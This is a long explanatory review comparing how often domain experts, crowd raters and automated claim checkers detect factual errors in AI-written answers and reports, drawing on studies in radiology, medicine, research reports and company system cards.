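Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, gave eight people the same 200 reports from a Chinese hospital. Half of the reports had no errors, and the other half contained 120 errors in total. Radiologists, not a language model, made these errors while writing the reports in their ordinary work. The researchers excluded any report if confirming the error required the original scan.

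| Readers (two per group) | All errors found | Omissions found | Wrong locations found | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior radiologists | 78% | 75% | 93% | 0% |
| Junior radiologists | 80% | 72% | 88% | 1% |
| Nonradiologists | 66% | 59% | 88% | 13% |
| Nonphysicians | 38% | 20% | 48% | 17% |

The nonradiologists, presumably doctors in other specialties, matched the junior radiologists on wrong locations but found fewer omissions. The nonphysicians found only a fifth of the omissions. This makes sense, because noticing an omission requires knowing what the report should include.

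Each group had two readers, so individual differences could account for some of the gaps. One nonphysician found 72% of the wrong locations and the other found 24%. But the better nonphysician found 46% of all errors, compared with 76% for the weakest radiologist.

The reference labels probably favoured the radiologists. The errors came from reports with a record of later changes, so hospital staff had presumably already noticed many of them. A junior radiologist then marked the errors with help from language models, and a senior radiologist made the final decision. The labels therefore likely omit errors that radiologists tend to overlook.

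More seniority did not help in this experiment, but it did in an earlier one with planted errors. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a review article, reports that senior radiologists in the earlier experiment caught 89.3% of the errors in 200 reports, while less senior radiologists and trainees caught 80.0%.

Radiology reports are full of technical language and conventions that outsiders don't know. Laypeople would probably catch more errors in a chatbot answer written for the general public, so the gap between them and doctors may be smaller for those answers.

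### Authors and crowd raters with the same source text

Nahum and colleagues compared Mechanical Turk workers with two of the paper's authors, whom they call experts. Both groups judged whether a short text was consistent with a supplied source. This required no outside knowledge, so any advantage the two authors had came from care and familiarity with the task.

The authors labelled 222 difficult cases, in which a model's verdict conflicted with the dataset's original label. Their kappa (agreement corrected for chance) was 0.49 before they discussed their verdicts, compared with −0.004 for crowd raters on the difficult cases.

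The crowd raters mostly erred by missing inconsistencies. Their majority verdict was "inconsistent" for only 24.2% of 400 items, while about 63% were inconsistent according to the original labels. By those labels, the crowd caught at most 38% of the inconsistent items. That limit would rise to about 48% if every error in the original labels were a consistent item wrongly marked inconsistent. Even among items that all three workers called consistent, 37.9% were inconsistent according to both the original and the corrected labels.

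These figures are for crowd workers who needed only 50 approved tasks and a 97% approval rate to take part. The researchers had already rejected almost half of the submitted work, often because the explanations were meaningless or copied. Workers who completed more items were more accurate, either because they learned or because careful people stayed longer.

The authors missed inconsistencies too. After labelling separately, they discussed the cases on which they disagreed, and 69.3% of the resulting label changes were from "consistent" to "inconsistent". Usually one of them had found a problem that the other had overlooked. Discussion raised their agreement to a kappa of 0.85, but their accuracy can't be measured because their agreed verdicts became the reference labels.

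Language models did much better than the crowd. Their combined labels matched the corrected reference labels fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.83, while the crowd's majority labels were close to random. As noted earlier, the way the researchers corrected the reference labels favoured the models somewhat. GPT-4's verdicts under four different prompts agreed with a kappa of 0.71, but this measures how consistently one model answers, and all four verdicts could share the same mistake.

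More experienced crowd raters can agree with one another and still differ from experts. In SummEval, the collection of news summaries mentioned earlier, workers with at least 10,000 approved tasks rated each summary's relevance, fluency, coherence and consistency. The workers agreed with one another about as much as the experts did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50 and 0.58 respectively), but their ratings had almost no correlation with the experts' ratings.

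### Specialists checking AI reports in their own field

The most demanding test of specialists used reports from "deep research" systems, which search the web and write a long answer with citations. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. Each had published at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author in the area they would check. Each student wrote six research questions, received reports on them from three AI systems, and chose the three reports they felt most confident about. The study used 15 such reports, which implies only about five specialists.

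The specialists checked about 40 claims per report against the published literature, without seeing an AI system's verdict. The researchers chose claims that were important to the report or that an automated checker had flagged as likely to be wrong. The specialists earned about $30 an hour on average, and they knew that they had to pass hidden test claims to receive full pay.

Huang and colleagues made most of the test claims by changing real sentences from the reports. They first studied the mistakes that AI systems make in such reports, then planted similar ones:

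- **Wrong source.** A sentence credited one finding about antibiotic resistance genes to a 2025 paper and another to a 2012 paper. The altered version swapped the two papers.
- **Wrong analysis.** "About one" resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells became one in every 300.
- **Too broad a conclusion.** A study had found that perseverance was among the factors associated with language learners' listening scores. The altered sentence called it the primary factor and said that motivation and age had little influence.

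For the true test claims, the researchers chose narrow statements with a citation, such as a single statistic. A language model checked that the cited source supported each statement, and a person then confirmed it. About a month after the main work, the specialists saw all the test claims and how the researchers had made them, and agreed with 99.3% of the intended verdicts. This is good evidence that the labels were sound, though it is easier to agree that a sentence is wrong after someone has explained the change.

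The specialists judged 60.8% of the 143 test claims correctly. A person who called every claim unsupported would have scored 84%, because 120 of the claims contained planted errors.

Huang and colleagues report the specialists' accuracy but not their recall, which must be between 53% and 73%. Of the specialists' 143 verdicts, 87 (60.8%) were correct. If they judged all 23 true claims correctly, they caught 64 of the 120 planted errors (53%). If they judged every true claim wrongly, they caught 87 (73%).

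| True claims judged correctly (of 23) | Planted errors caught (of 120) | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 64 | 53% | 100% |
| 19 | 68 | 57% | 94% |
| 11 | 76 | 63% | 86% |
| 0 | 87 | 73% | 79% |

The actual recall is probably in the lower half of this range. The true claims were narrow and came with a supporting source, so a specialist who opened the source should have accepted most of them. However, people who know they are being tested may become too suspicious and reject some true claims.

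The 60.8% would be a poor guide to the specialists' accuracy on ordinary claims. Without the planted errors, 27% of the claims in the test set were unsupported. If the specialists caught 57% of errors and accepted 83% of true claims, as in the table's second row, their accuracy on such material would be about 76%. So the crowd raters who scored 75.1% on Gemini's sentences were not necessarily better at checking facts than these specialists, since the two groups checked different material with different shares of errors.

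The specialists took their time. The project took more than 400 hours in total, and about two thirds of the specialists' time went into this first round. That suggests roughly 15 to 25 minutes per claim, compared with about 2.4 minutes per sentence in the first wave of Jain and colleagues' study. The specialists also reported high confidence in their verdicts.

Part of the explanation may be that the planted errors tested careful source-checking more than subject knowledge. A soil scientist may not remember which of two papers reported a particular finding, and one gene per 300 cells may sound as plausible as one per 1,000. Specialists might do better on errors that contradict basic facts in their field. Fatigue may also have contributed. In a pilot, the researchers saw attention decline as people worked through a long report.

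Huang and colleagues conclude that even experts are unreliable when they label such claims without help. Their evidence supports this for a first pass through difficult claims, but it comes from very few people. Even if the 143 verdicts were independent, the 60.8% would have a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The same specialists reached 90.9% after reviewing arguments made by AI checkers, so they could recognise many of the errors they had missed once they had the evidence.

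### Graduates marking errors in long answers

Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) asked people with a degree in the relevant subject to mark any errors they found in answers. Their dataset, HaluQuestQA, has 698 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each question has a popular answer by a Reddit user and one by GPT-4, both about 100 words on average.

The annotators came from Prolific, which also supplied crowd raters for many of the studies above, but they needed an undergraduate or graduate degree in one of seven subjects. After a trial with ten questions, the researchers chose three people per subject. The annotators highlighted passages that were false, irrelevant or incomplete, as well as unhelpful references and misconceptions in the question. They had to give a reason for every mark, with web sources where possible. Each question took them 15 to 20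 minutes, about ten times as long as the crowd raters in the study by Gienapp and colleagues spent on a pair of answers.

Some of the marks show what subject knowledge can add. One answer gave two reasons why people can sleep through the night: the body produces less urine, and the hormone vasopressin reduces urine production. The annotator objected that these are not separate causes, since the hormone causes the reduction. A crowd rater who looked up each statement separately would probably have found both true.

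Other marks look more like the work of an ordinary web user. One annotator disputed the idea that GPS is free, arguing that American taxpayers fund it, and cited both the official GPS website and Quora, where anyone can post an answer.

The annotators made about 1,800 marks, but the dataset has no independent list of errors, so the share of errors they caught is unknown. Sachdeva and colleagues measured annotators' agreement only on which answer was better, not on where the errors were. They used about 15% of the questions, and Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.36, ranging from 0.01 in physics to 0.59 in law. The figures for single subjects are unreliable because each is based on roughly 15 questions.

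The graduates' average agreement is no higher than the 0.41 that Gienapp and colleagues obtained from crowd raters comparing pairs of answers. The crowd raters judged qualities other than factual correctness, so the similarity doesn't show whether graduates judge facts better. But it suggests that a degree in the subject won't make people agree on which answer is better, even when they spend 15 minutes on the comparison.

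### What experts notice, and what they miss

Domain experts can spot false statements that sound right to non-experts. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026), ten domain experts reviewed model answers to scholarly questions without a list of errors to look for. All ten described some kind of incorrect answer. Three pointed out that the model had confused technical concepts, and five were concerned about plausible but false statements that would mislead non-experts. A crowd rater might not think to look up these errors. However, the study doesn't show how many errors the experts missed, because it recorded only what they noticed.

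Experts are also better at judging how much an error matters. In MedExpert, general practitioners made this judgement when they rechecked the answers. A developer who wants to penalise dangerous errors more than harmless ones needs that judgement, even if a crowd rater could have found both kinds.

However, people who know a field may trust their memory when they should check a source. This is one possible reason the medical professionals in Cecil and Freedman's study caught a small share of the errors.

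Expert knowledge can also be narrower than a job title suggests. Huang and colleagues found in their pilot that a specialist in training language models by reinforcement learning was slower and made more mistakes when checking a report on retrieval (giving models documents to draw on), and that a retrieval specialist had the same trouble with a report on reinforcement learning. Senior academics were often less familiar with fine details than current PhD students. Adding a second expert did not reliably help, because one from a slightly different specialty tended to defer to the first. These observations are weaker evidence than the main experiment because the researchers give no error rates for them.

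A recheck of ExpertQA, a dataset of expert-written questions and model answers labelled by experts, suggests that experts' confident labels can also be wrong. Huang and colleagues took 100 sentences labelled "definitely correct" and 100 labelled "definitely incorrect". Their automated checker disagreed with 90 of the 200 labels. They set aside 14 sentences that contained nothing to verify, then sent 30 of the remaining 76 to other experts without showing them the original labels or the checker's results. The new experts agreed with the checker on 28 of the 30.

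One sentence labelled correct defined an in-memory database as one that never saves data to disk, although many such databases do. If the rate of 28 out of 30 held for all 76 disagreements, about 71 of the 200 labels (35%) would be wrong. That percentage would not apply to the whole dataset, because the researchers chose equal numbers of the two labels. The new experts could also use search engines and language models, so they did not have to rely on memory alone and might have repeated some of the checker's mistakes.

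### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would give experts and crowd raters the same answers, the same time and the same access to search. Existing studies usually change at least one of these along with expertise. Cecil and Freedman's groups read different sections under different rules about sources, and Wu and Aji's graduates spent much longer on each pair of answers than the crowd raters had to spend. Zhou and colleagues gave everyone the same reports but let reading time vary and measured it as an outcome.

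One suitable experiment would give long chatbot answers with naturally occurring errors to crowd raters, people who work in the field, and specialists in the exact topic. Half of each group, chosen at random, could search the web, and everyone would have the same amount of time per answer. The difference between the groups without search would show how much experts' existing knowledge helps them catch errors. If that difference disappeared with search, developers could give crowd raters better tools and more time instead of hiring experts.

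When setting the reference labels, reviewers should not know who flagged a passage. They should also check a random sample of passages that nobody flagged, since expert raters may share blind spots with the experts who write the labels. Each group would need far more than two or five people to separate the effect of training from differences between individuals.

Even if experts and crowd raters had equal time, they would not cost the same. Cecil and Freedman paid general practitioners $130 an hour, nearly ten times what Gienapp and colleagues paid crowd raters. A developer with a fixed budget would also want to know whether an expert finds more errors in one hour than a crowd rater finds in ten.

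## How do automated claim checkers work, and how much do they catch?

On sentences from ordinary chatbot answers, Google DeepMind's automated claim checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual crowd raters. On much harder research reports, the best checker in one comparison caught about 80% of the unsupported sentences and wrongly rejected about 8% of the supported ones. Four older designs caught 59% to 80% of the unsupported sentences but also rejected 42% to 63% of the supported ones.

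### One sentence, step by step

Suppose an answer about the Leaning Tower of Pisa contains this sentence: "Work on this beautiful tower began in 1173 and ended in 1372, and it has nine storeys." The three facts come from a test answer in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* by Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025). The dates are right, but the tower has eight storeys. A typical checker would go through six steps:

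1. Split the sentence. A language model rewrites it as four short statements: work on the tower began in 1173, work on the tower ended in 1372, the tower has nine storeys, and the tower is beautiful.
2. Make each statement understandable alone. "The tower has nine storeys" could refer to thousands of buildings, so the model replaces "the tower" with "the Leaning Tower of Pisa".
3. Drop what nobody can check. Whether the tower is beautiful is an opinion, which leaves three claims.
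4. Search. The checker writes a query for each claim, such as "Leaning Tower of Pisa number of storeys", and collects either the short extracts that a search engine displays or the full pages.
5. Judge. A language model compares each claim with the evidence. It should find support for both dates and a contradiction for the number of storeys. If the search had found nothing about storeys, the verdict would be "inconclusive" or "not supported".
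6. Combine the verdicts. The checker can report that the evidence supports two claims out of three, or it can reject the whole sentence because one claim in it is false.

When a checker first splits an answer into separate claims, it loses some errors that lie in how the facts connect. The GPT-5 judge in Cecil and Freedman's medical study avoided this problem by giving one verdict on each whole section.

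The last step can greatly increase the number of false alarms. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 10% of true claims, and its mistakes are independent. If one failed claim is enough to reject a sentence, the checker will reject 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, of sentences that contain three true claims. With five true claims per sentence, it will reject 41%.

### From FActScore to FIRE

The best-known checkers all follow some version of this procedure.

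| Checker | Year | What it checks | How it finds evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 2023 | All atomic claims | Looks in a fixed source, usually Wikipedia |
| SAFE | 2024 | Atomic claims relevant to the question | Runs several Google searches per claim |
| VeriScore | 2024 | Only claims that evidence could settle | Searches and judges in a single pass |
| Factcheck-GPT | 2024 | Atomic claims | Retrieves evidence, then also writes a correction |
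| FIRE | 2025 | Claims that another program has extracted | Searches again until it is confident of a verdict |

FActScore was tested on biographies, and Wikipedia covers many of the people a user might ask about. The paper defines an answer's "factual precision" as the share of its claims that the source supports. This measures the answer, not how often a checker is right when it flags a claim.

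SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) checks claims against the web instead of a fixed source, so it can check answers on many more subjects. According to Findeis and colleagues, its developers reported that it sometimes outperformed non-expert annotators.

The checkers from 2023 and 2024 are now mainly of historical interest because the language models that first powered them are obsolete. But their basic procedure is still in use, and later researchers have rerun several of the checkers with newer models.

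### Fifty runs per sentence

Jain and colleagues at DeepMind trained a single model to split a sentence into claims, search the web for reputable evidence, select word-for-word quotations, explain what they imply, and rate each claim and then the whole sentence.

A language model can give a different result each time it runs, so the researchers ran the checker 50 times on every sentence. A program discarded any run with output in the wrong format, and the most common verdict among the valid runs became the final one. The share of valid runs that agreed with it was the confidence score. For example, if 48 runs were valid and 36 of them called a sentence inaccurate, the verdict would be "inaccurate" with 75% confidence.

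| Who checked the 1,918 Gemini sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One crowd rater, first wave | 75.1% |
| Majority of the crowd raters, first wave | 80.6% |
| One crowd rater, later and more practised wave | 82.7% |
| DeepMind's checker, majority of up to 50 runs | 87.7% |

The checker misjudged roughly 236 sentences, while a crowd rater with first-wave accuracy would have misjudged 478. This comparison favours the checker because it sets one person's verdict against a vote among 50 runs. Using majority verdicts from the first wave, which averaged 5.5 ratings per sentence, reduces the gap in accuracy from about 13 percentage points to 7.

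The checker's accuracy, like the raters', can't be converted into a detection rate, so the checker may have done better than the raters mainly by raising fewer false alarms.

The confidence score was a good predictor of the checker's mistakes. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the checker was 60.5% accurate, while the crowd raters' majority verdict was 71.3% accurate. The checker's accuracy on the other 1,638 sentences works out to about 92%. The low-confidence sentences were 15% of the total but accounted for nearly half of the checker's mistakes.

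High confidence shows only that the runs agreed, and all 50 may have relied on the same mistaken web page. Checking a 30-sentence answer this way also takes 1,500 runs.

### Checkers on research reports

Huang and colleagues tested seven kinds of checker on the test set of a benchmark called DeepFact-Bench. The set contains 621 sentences from the AI-written research reports described in the previous section, and 120 of the sentences contain planted errors. In the main tests, all the checkers ran on the same language model, GPT-4.1, so differences between them come mostly from their design.

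The published scores measure how well a checker identifies supported sentences, so they have to be converted to show how many errors it caught. "Recall" in the paper is the share of supported sentences that a checker accepted. The conversion requires knowing how many of the 621 sentences were supported. The paper doesn't give that number, but the accuracy, precision and recall of nearly every checker are consistent with about 381 supported sentences and 240 unsupported ones.

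For SAFE, the conversion from these reconstructed counts goes as follows:

- SAFE accepted 40.6% of the supported sentences, which is 155 of 381.
- Of all the sentences it accepted, 76.3% were supported. It therefore accepted 155 ÷ 0.763 = 203 sentences, and 48 of those were unsupported.
- It caught the remaining 192 of the 240 unsupported sentences, or 80%.
- It wrongly rejected 226 of the 381 supported sentences, or 59%.

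These figures imply that SAFE correctly classified 347 of the 621 sentences (155 + 192), or 55.9%, which matches its published accuracy.

| Checker | Errors caught | Supported sentences rejected | Precision of flags | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factcheck-GPT | 61% | 49% | 44% | 55.0% |
| SAFE | 80% | 59% | 46% | 55.9% |
| VeriScore | 77% | 63% | 44% | 52.5% |
| FIRE | 59% | 42% | 47% | 58.5% |
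| GPT-Researcher | 22% | 1% | 93% | 69.1% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 77% | 12% | 80% | 83.4% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 80% | 8% | 86% | 87.2% |

The paper's description of the dataset implies slightly different counts. If 27% of the sentences outside the hidden test set are unsupported, the rate given earlier for claims without planted errors, then adding the 120 planted errors gives about 249 unsupported sentences and 372 supported ones. With those counts, SAFE would have caught 81% of errors, DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 78%, and GPT-Researcher 26%. Only GPT-Researcher's figure changes much. The table leaves out a seventh checker, SmolAgents, because its published scores don't fit either set of counts.

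An "error" here is any sentence whose reference label is contradictory or inconclusive. Some of these sentences may be true but lack adequate evidence in the published literature.

### Why the older checkers rejected so much

SAFE caught 80% of the errors, but it rejected 418 of the 621 sentences (67%), and rejecting that share at random would catch about 67% of the errors. Accepting every sentence would have given an accuracy of 61%, higher than that of any of the four older designs.

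This is partly because these checkers rely on short extracts from search results, while the evidence for a sentence in a research report is often spread throughout a paper or across several. When the extracts are inconclusive, the checkers tend to label the sentence "unsupported".

The older checkers judge atomic claims, so Huang and colleagues had to combine the verdicts for each sentence. They rejected a sentence if any claim in it failed, which increased false alarms. If a typical sentence contained three claims and the mistakes were independent, SAFE could have rejected 59% of true sentences by rejecting only 26% of true claims. The test also used text of a kind the checkers' developers didn't have in mind. The checkers would probably raise fewer false alarms on a biography, where one extract can confirm a date of birth.

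Huang and colleagues adapted GPT-Researcher, a program that writes research reports, to check claims. It rejected almost no supported sentences but missed nearly four in five errors. It tended to accept a sentence when it found sources on the same topic. A larger search budget raised the cost from $0.18 to $0.28 per sentence without improving accuracy.

### Reading whole documents

Huang and colleagues designed DeepFact-Eval to check details as well as topics. It first reads the whole report to work out what a sentence means in context. It then runs several different searches, summarises the documents it finds and asks follow-up questions about each one. For example, if a report says perseverance was the primary factor in students' scores, a summary might confirm only that the study examined perseverance. A follow-up question could ask how the study ranked perseverance against the other factors.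 If the evidence is still insufficient, the checker can search once more before giving a verdict.

Checking each sentence this way with GPT-4.1 required about 517,000 input tokens and cost $1.16 at December 2025 prices, so checking 30 sentences would cost about $35. By the earlier estimate, a crowd rater's check would cost $16 to $30.

A cheaper version checks related sentences together. Huang and colleagues describe the loss of quality as minor, and the share of supported sentences that the checker accepted did stay at 88% to 89%. The conversion shows a larger loss in what matters for finding errors:

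| Sentences checked together | Cost per sentence | Errors caught | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.16 | 77% | 83.4% |
| 5 | $0.30 | 62% | 77.9% |
| 10 | $0.21 | 56% | 76.3% |

In groups of ten, the checker missed 44% of errors instead of 23%. The published recall does not show this drop in performance.

The reference labels are probably biased toward DeepFact-Eval. After their first reading, the specialists reviewed objections from three AI checkers and changed a label when they found the objection convincing. Two of the three were versions of DeepFact-Eval, and none were SAFE, VeriScore or the other older designs. The GPT-5 judge had a similar advantage in the medical study. The bias is unlikely to explain DeepFact-Eval's lead of 25 percentage points in accuracy over the best older design, but it makes DeepFact-Eval's 80% detection rate somewhat too high.

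Huang and colleagues also tested DeepFact-Eval on SciFact, an older dataset whose labels it had not influenced. SciFact pairs scientific claims with paper abstracts. DeepFact-Eval agreed with 159 of 188 labels, or 84.6%. One of the 29 disagreements was about the claim that the gene CHEK2 "is not associated with breast cancer", which SciFact labelled true. The abstract reported no convincing link for common variants of the gene, but it also mentioned a rare mutation that might more than double the risk.

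Huang and colleagues found that the abstract did not justify SciFact's label in 12 of the 29 disagreements. Experts then reviewed the other 17 and could decide only ten, four of them in the checker's favor. The researchers extrapolated from those ten to an accuracy of 94.7%. The true figure may be lower, because reviewing only disagreements could raise the checker's score but not lower it. The checker's verdict may also have been wrong where the label was faulty.

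The same research allows a direct comparison between specialists and an automated checker, because both judged the same 143 hidden test claims and were scored against the same labels, which did not depend on either of them. The specialists were right 60.8% of the time, while the breakdown of verdicts implies that SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 was right about 73% of the time. Both were less accurate than rejecting every claim, which would have been right 84% of the time.

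False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use than the main table suggests. Errors made up 39% of the test sentences, partly because some were planted. If only 27% of sentences were unsupported, and the checkers flagged supported and unsupported sentences at the same rates as in the test, about 33% of SAFE's flags would be right, compared with 78% for DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5. Better models should improve these figures, as the change from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 did.

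### Choosing between two long answers

Findeis and colleagues tested whether a claim checker helps a language model choose the more accurate of two answers, a task that crowd raters often do. They took 100 questions from LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for detailed factual answers, and had GPT-4o mini write two answers to each. Most answers were about five sentences long, and the rest were about eight. The researchers changed one to three names, numbers or dates in one answer of each pair, trying to keep its style the same, and corrected any obvious errors in the other.

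The checker was a modified version of SAFE. It dropped SAFE's relevance step because a false statement can matter even when it has little to do with the question. By default, it ran up to three searches per claim. A language model then used the results for both answers to choose the better answer.

| Judge | Chose the answer without planted errors |
|---|---|
| Three human annotators, ties left out | 77% |
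| GPT-4o with a simple prompt | 63% |
| GPT-4o with a simple prompt and the checker | 81% |
| GPT-4o with a detailed prompt | 78% |
| GPT-4o with a detailed prompt and the checker | 80% |

The judges with the checker matched the reference more often than the non-expert annotators did, but only by three or four percentage points, which could easily be chance with 100 pairs. However, the human figure excludes the 18% of verdicts in which annotators called a tie. Counting each tie as half correct would lower the figure to 72%.

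Converting these figures in the same rough way as Wu and Aji's win rates suggests that the annotators noticed an error in about 44% of pairs and the best judge with the checker noticed one in about 62%. The annotators' figure is well above the 19% for Wu and Aji's crowd raters, but the two experiments used different answers, errors and people.

A more detailed prompt helped GPT-4o almost as much as the checker did. The prompt told the model to write its own answer before comparing the two it was judging, which by itself raised its score from 63% to 78%. The checker added only two more points. When Findeis and colleagues gave GPT-4o a search tool without the checker's fixed sequence of steps, they found no notable improvement, so the procedure seems to have mattered more than web access for 2024-era models.

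The unedited answers may also have contained natural errors that the researchers did not notice. A judge that found a serious one might have made a reasonable choice that counted as a mistake.

### Graders inside AI companies

AI companies use similar systems to measure how often their own models make false statements. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes two graders. One is a language model with web access that looks for major and minor errors in answers to prompts typical of ChatGPT use. The other uses an earlier model, o3, which first lists all the factual claims relevant to the prompt. It then receives the claims in batches of ten, with the prompt and the full answer, and uses a browser to mark each one true, false or unsure.

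OpenAI had people independently judge the claims that the first grader had extracted, and they agreed with the grader on 75% of them. Staff then inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the people did. The system card reports no such check for the o3 grader.

An agreement rate of 75% can't show who was right. Suppose the grader and the people disagree on 25 of 100 claims. If all 75 shared verdicts are correct and the grader is right about 20 of the disputed claims, its accuracy is 95% and the people's is 80%. If the people are right about 20 of the disputed claims, the figures are reversed. Both would be less accurate if some of the shared verdicts were wrong.

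The 75% agreement might not be much better than chance. If the grader called 20% of claims false and the people called 10% false, they would agree on 74% of claims even if their verdicts were unrelated. OpenAI does not report how often either side called a claim false, so readers can't correct the figure for chance.

The inspection of disagreements is therefore the more important evidence. Its result fits the other studies in which automated checkers found errors that people had overlooked. But OpenAI does not say how many disagreements it inspected or whether the inspectors knew which verdict came from the grader. The people also judged only claims that the grader had extracted, so this check could not reveal false statements that the grader had missed.

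A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a different test. OpenAI ran the model on past ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error, then measured how often the new answer contained any error and how often it repeated the reported one. The section on these results gives no figure for agreement between graders and people. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update on two related models, also has a section on user-flagged cases.

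Building a test from users' reports has the advantage that the errors occurred in real use. But every conversation in the test then contains a statement that seemed wrong to somebody, so the test will include few conversations with the kinds of error that users rarely notice.

Published error rates can also change for reasons unrelated to the model's answers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived versions of OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra. Astra's hallucination rate (the rate at which it made false statements) went from 4.2% to 2% and back. The rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. Sol's published rate was therefore about three times Astra's at first, then nearly five times, then about three times again. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on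 the exact model version, test setup and run. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy objected that the system card did not even give the number of test items.

When errors are this rare, the grader's false alarms can make up much of the reported rate. Suppose a grader catches 80% of false claims. If it also flags 1% of true claims, a reported rate of 4.2% means about 4.1% of claims are false. If it flags 3% of true claims, the same reported rate means only about 1.6% are false. Unlike an agreement rate with human raters, a count of the grader's hits and false alarms on claims with reliable labels would distinguish between these two cases.

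## Which kinds of error does each checker miss?

Claim checkers that split an answer into separate statements can pass a text in which every statement is true but the whole is false. Laypeople reading technical text miss most omissions, which experts usually notice. Researchers don't appear to have measured how often crowd raters, experts and claim checkers each detect invented citations and overgeneralisation.

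Huang and colleagues sort 22 kinds of error that AI systems make in research reports into three groups, based on the stage of work where they arise. Collection errors concern the sources, such as a citation to a paper that doesn't exist. Analysis errors distort what the sources found, for example by changing a number or reversing cause and effect. Generalisation errors stretch a finding too far. The specialists in their study faced planted errors from all three groups, but the published accuracy isn't broken down by group.

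### What reviewers complained about in the medical study

In Cecil and Freedman's study, annotators and the GPT-5 judge flagged sections of medical answers and wrote a comment explaining each flag. General practitioners later sorted 1,210 of these comments into six categories, and could put a comment in more than one.

| Subject of the comment | AI researchers (184 comments) | Students (285) | Medical professionals (149) | GPT-5 judge (592) |
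|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 29% | 28% | 21% | 16% |
| Numbers | 12% | 19% | 6% | 13% |
| Other medical information | 40% | 30% | 21% | 48% |
| Missing information | 18% | 14% | 25% | 17% |
| Clarity | 29% | 24% | 27% | 36% |
| Other | 15% | 15% | 26% | 19% |

These percentages are shares of comments, not detection rates. Nobody counted all the faulty citations in the answers, so the 29% can't show how many of them the AI researchers found. A reader who commented on one bad citation and nothing else would score 100% in that row.

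About 95 of the judge's comments (16%) were about citations, as were about 53 of the AI researchers' (29%). The judge read all 2,161 sections that contained a claim, while the AI researchers covered only 753, so the judge made about four citation comments per 100 sections and the AI researchers about seven. Students also made about four, although citations made up a much larger share of their comments than of the judge's. These rates are rough too, because several annotators may have commented on the same section.

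Fact-checkers found an error in about 86% of the sections with a comment about a number and 75% of those with a comment about a citation, compared with 71% of all the sections they reviewed. The errors they found may not have been the ones the comments described.

In the re-check of the MedExpert dataset, 62% of the 32 upheld errors that the judge had missed were in sections with a comment about clarity. This was true of 31% of the 51 upheld errors that only the judge had found, where comments about medical facts were more common. The judge may therefore be better at spotting plainly false statements than confusing or misleading ones, though both samples are small.

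### Wrong names and numbers

Automated checkers are suited to catching wrong dates and names because these errors usually sit within a single claim. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes VeriFin, which compares financial claims with filed data and tests the arithmetic with a logic solver. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the systems it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92, catching 85% to 99%. Few chatbot answers are about figures filed in such an orderly form.

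Crowd raters do much worse when they have to rely on what they know, as the 2024 experiment by Nahar, Seo and colleagues showed.

Language models that judge a passage without looking anything up can notice that something is wrong but point to the wrong words. For *ReFACT*, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2026) took 1,001 answers from a Reddit forum where people with scientific training answer questions. The researchers had a model swap a term or negate a statement in each answer, then had people confirm that the result was false but plausible. In one answer about cells replicating, "your DNA" became "your RNA".

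When asked to mark the error, GPT-4o located 66% of the negated statements but only 47% of the swapped terms. Llama 3.3 70B located 69% of the negated statements and 13% of the swapped terms. The scoring explains some of the gap, because a mark had to match the error closely. Marking the whole sentence was correct for a negation but would usually fail for a swap, where the target was only the term.

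Most wrong marks, however, were unrelated to the error. Wang and colleagues examined 5,826 of them, made by Gemma and Llama models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. About 61% had no connection in meaning to the error, and 91% shared no characters with it. The researchers conclude that models mark prominent scientific terms instead of the error. That fits only some of the data, since technical terms and names made up about 21% of the wrong marks and generic phrases made up 35%.

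The researchers also argue that larger models won't solve the problem, because the share of unrelated marks was still 61% for the 70-billion-parameter model. All the models they tested are far weaker than those available in late 2026, so the result is a poor estimate of how often current judges make this mistake. But it shows why a correct verdict on a whole answer is weak evidence that the judge found the error.

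GPT-4o also did worse when it compared a correct answer with an altered one (F1 score of 0.53) than when it judged answers one at a time (0.67). People who rate answers for AI companies often make the same kind of comparison, but the experiment did not test people.

### Invented and misattributed citations

One AI-written report in Huang and colleagues' dataset stated that 75% of American participants in a 2024 trial called PILLAR preferred injections to daily pills for preventing HIV. The press release it cited did not mention the trial, which was not due to finish until December 2025. Other trials had found similar preferences, so a reader who judged the claim by its plausibility instead of opening the link would probably have missed the error.

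Checkers that read only short search extracts tend to reject whatever the search fails to confirm, so they would probably flag an invented study, along with many real but obscure ones. General research agents tend to accept any source on the claim's topic, so they can miss misattributions. For example, Huang and colleagues swapped two papers that were both about antibiotic resistance genes.

Even DeepFact-Eval can miss an error when it checks the cited paper but not the earlier work that paper describes. One report said that researchers had proposed training special reward models to evaluate long texts. DeepFact-Eval accepted the sentence because the cited paper described an earlier work that way. A human annotator rejected it because the earlier work had used existing language models as judges and had not trained a reward model.

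A search can rarely prove that a source doesn't exist. Cecil and Freedman let their fact-checkers answer that a lack of evidence pointed to a fabrication, and the fact-checkers did so in 9% of their verdicts on sections. This option is necessary, but it can lead to false alarms, as it may have with the claim about long-term fatigue after Rocky Mountain spotted fever.

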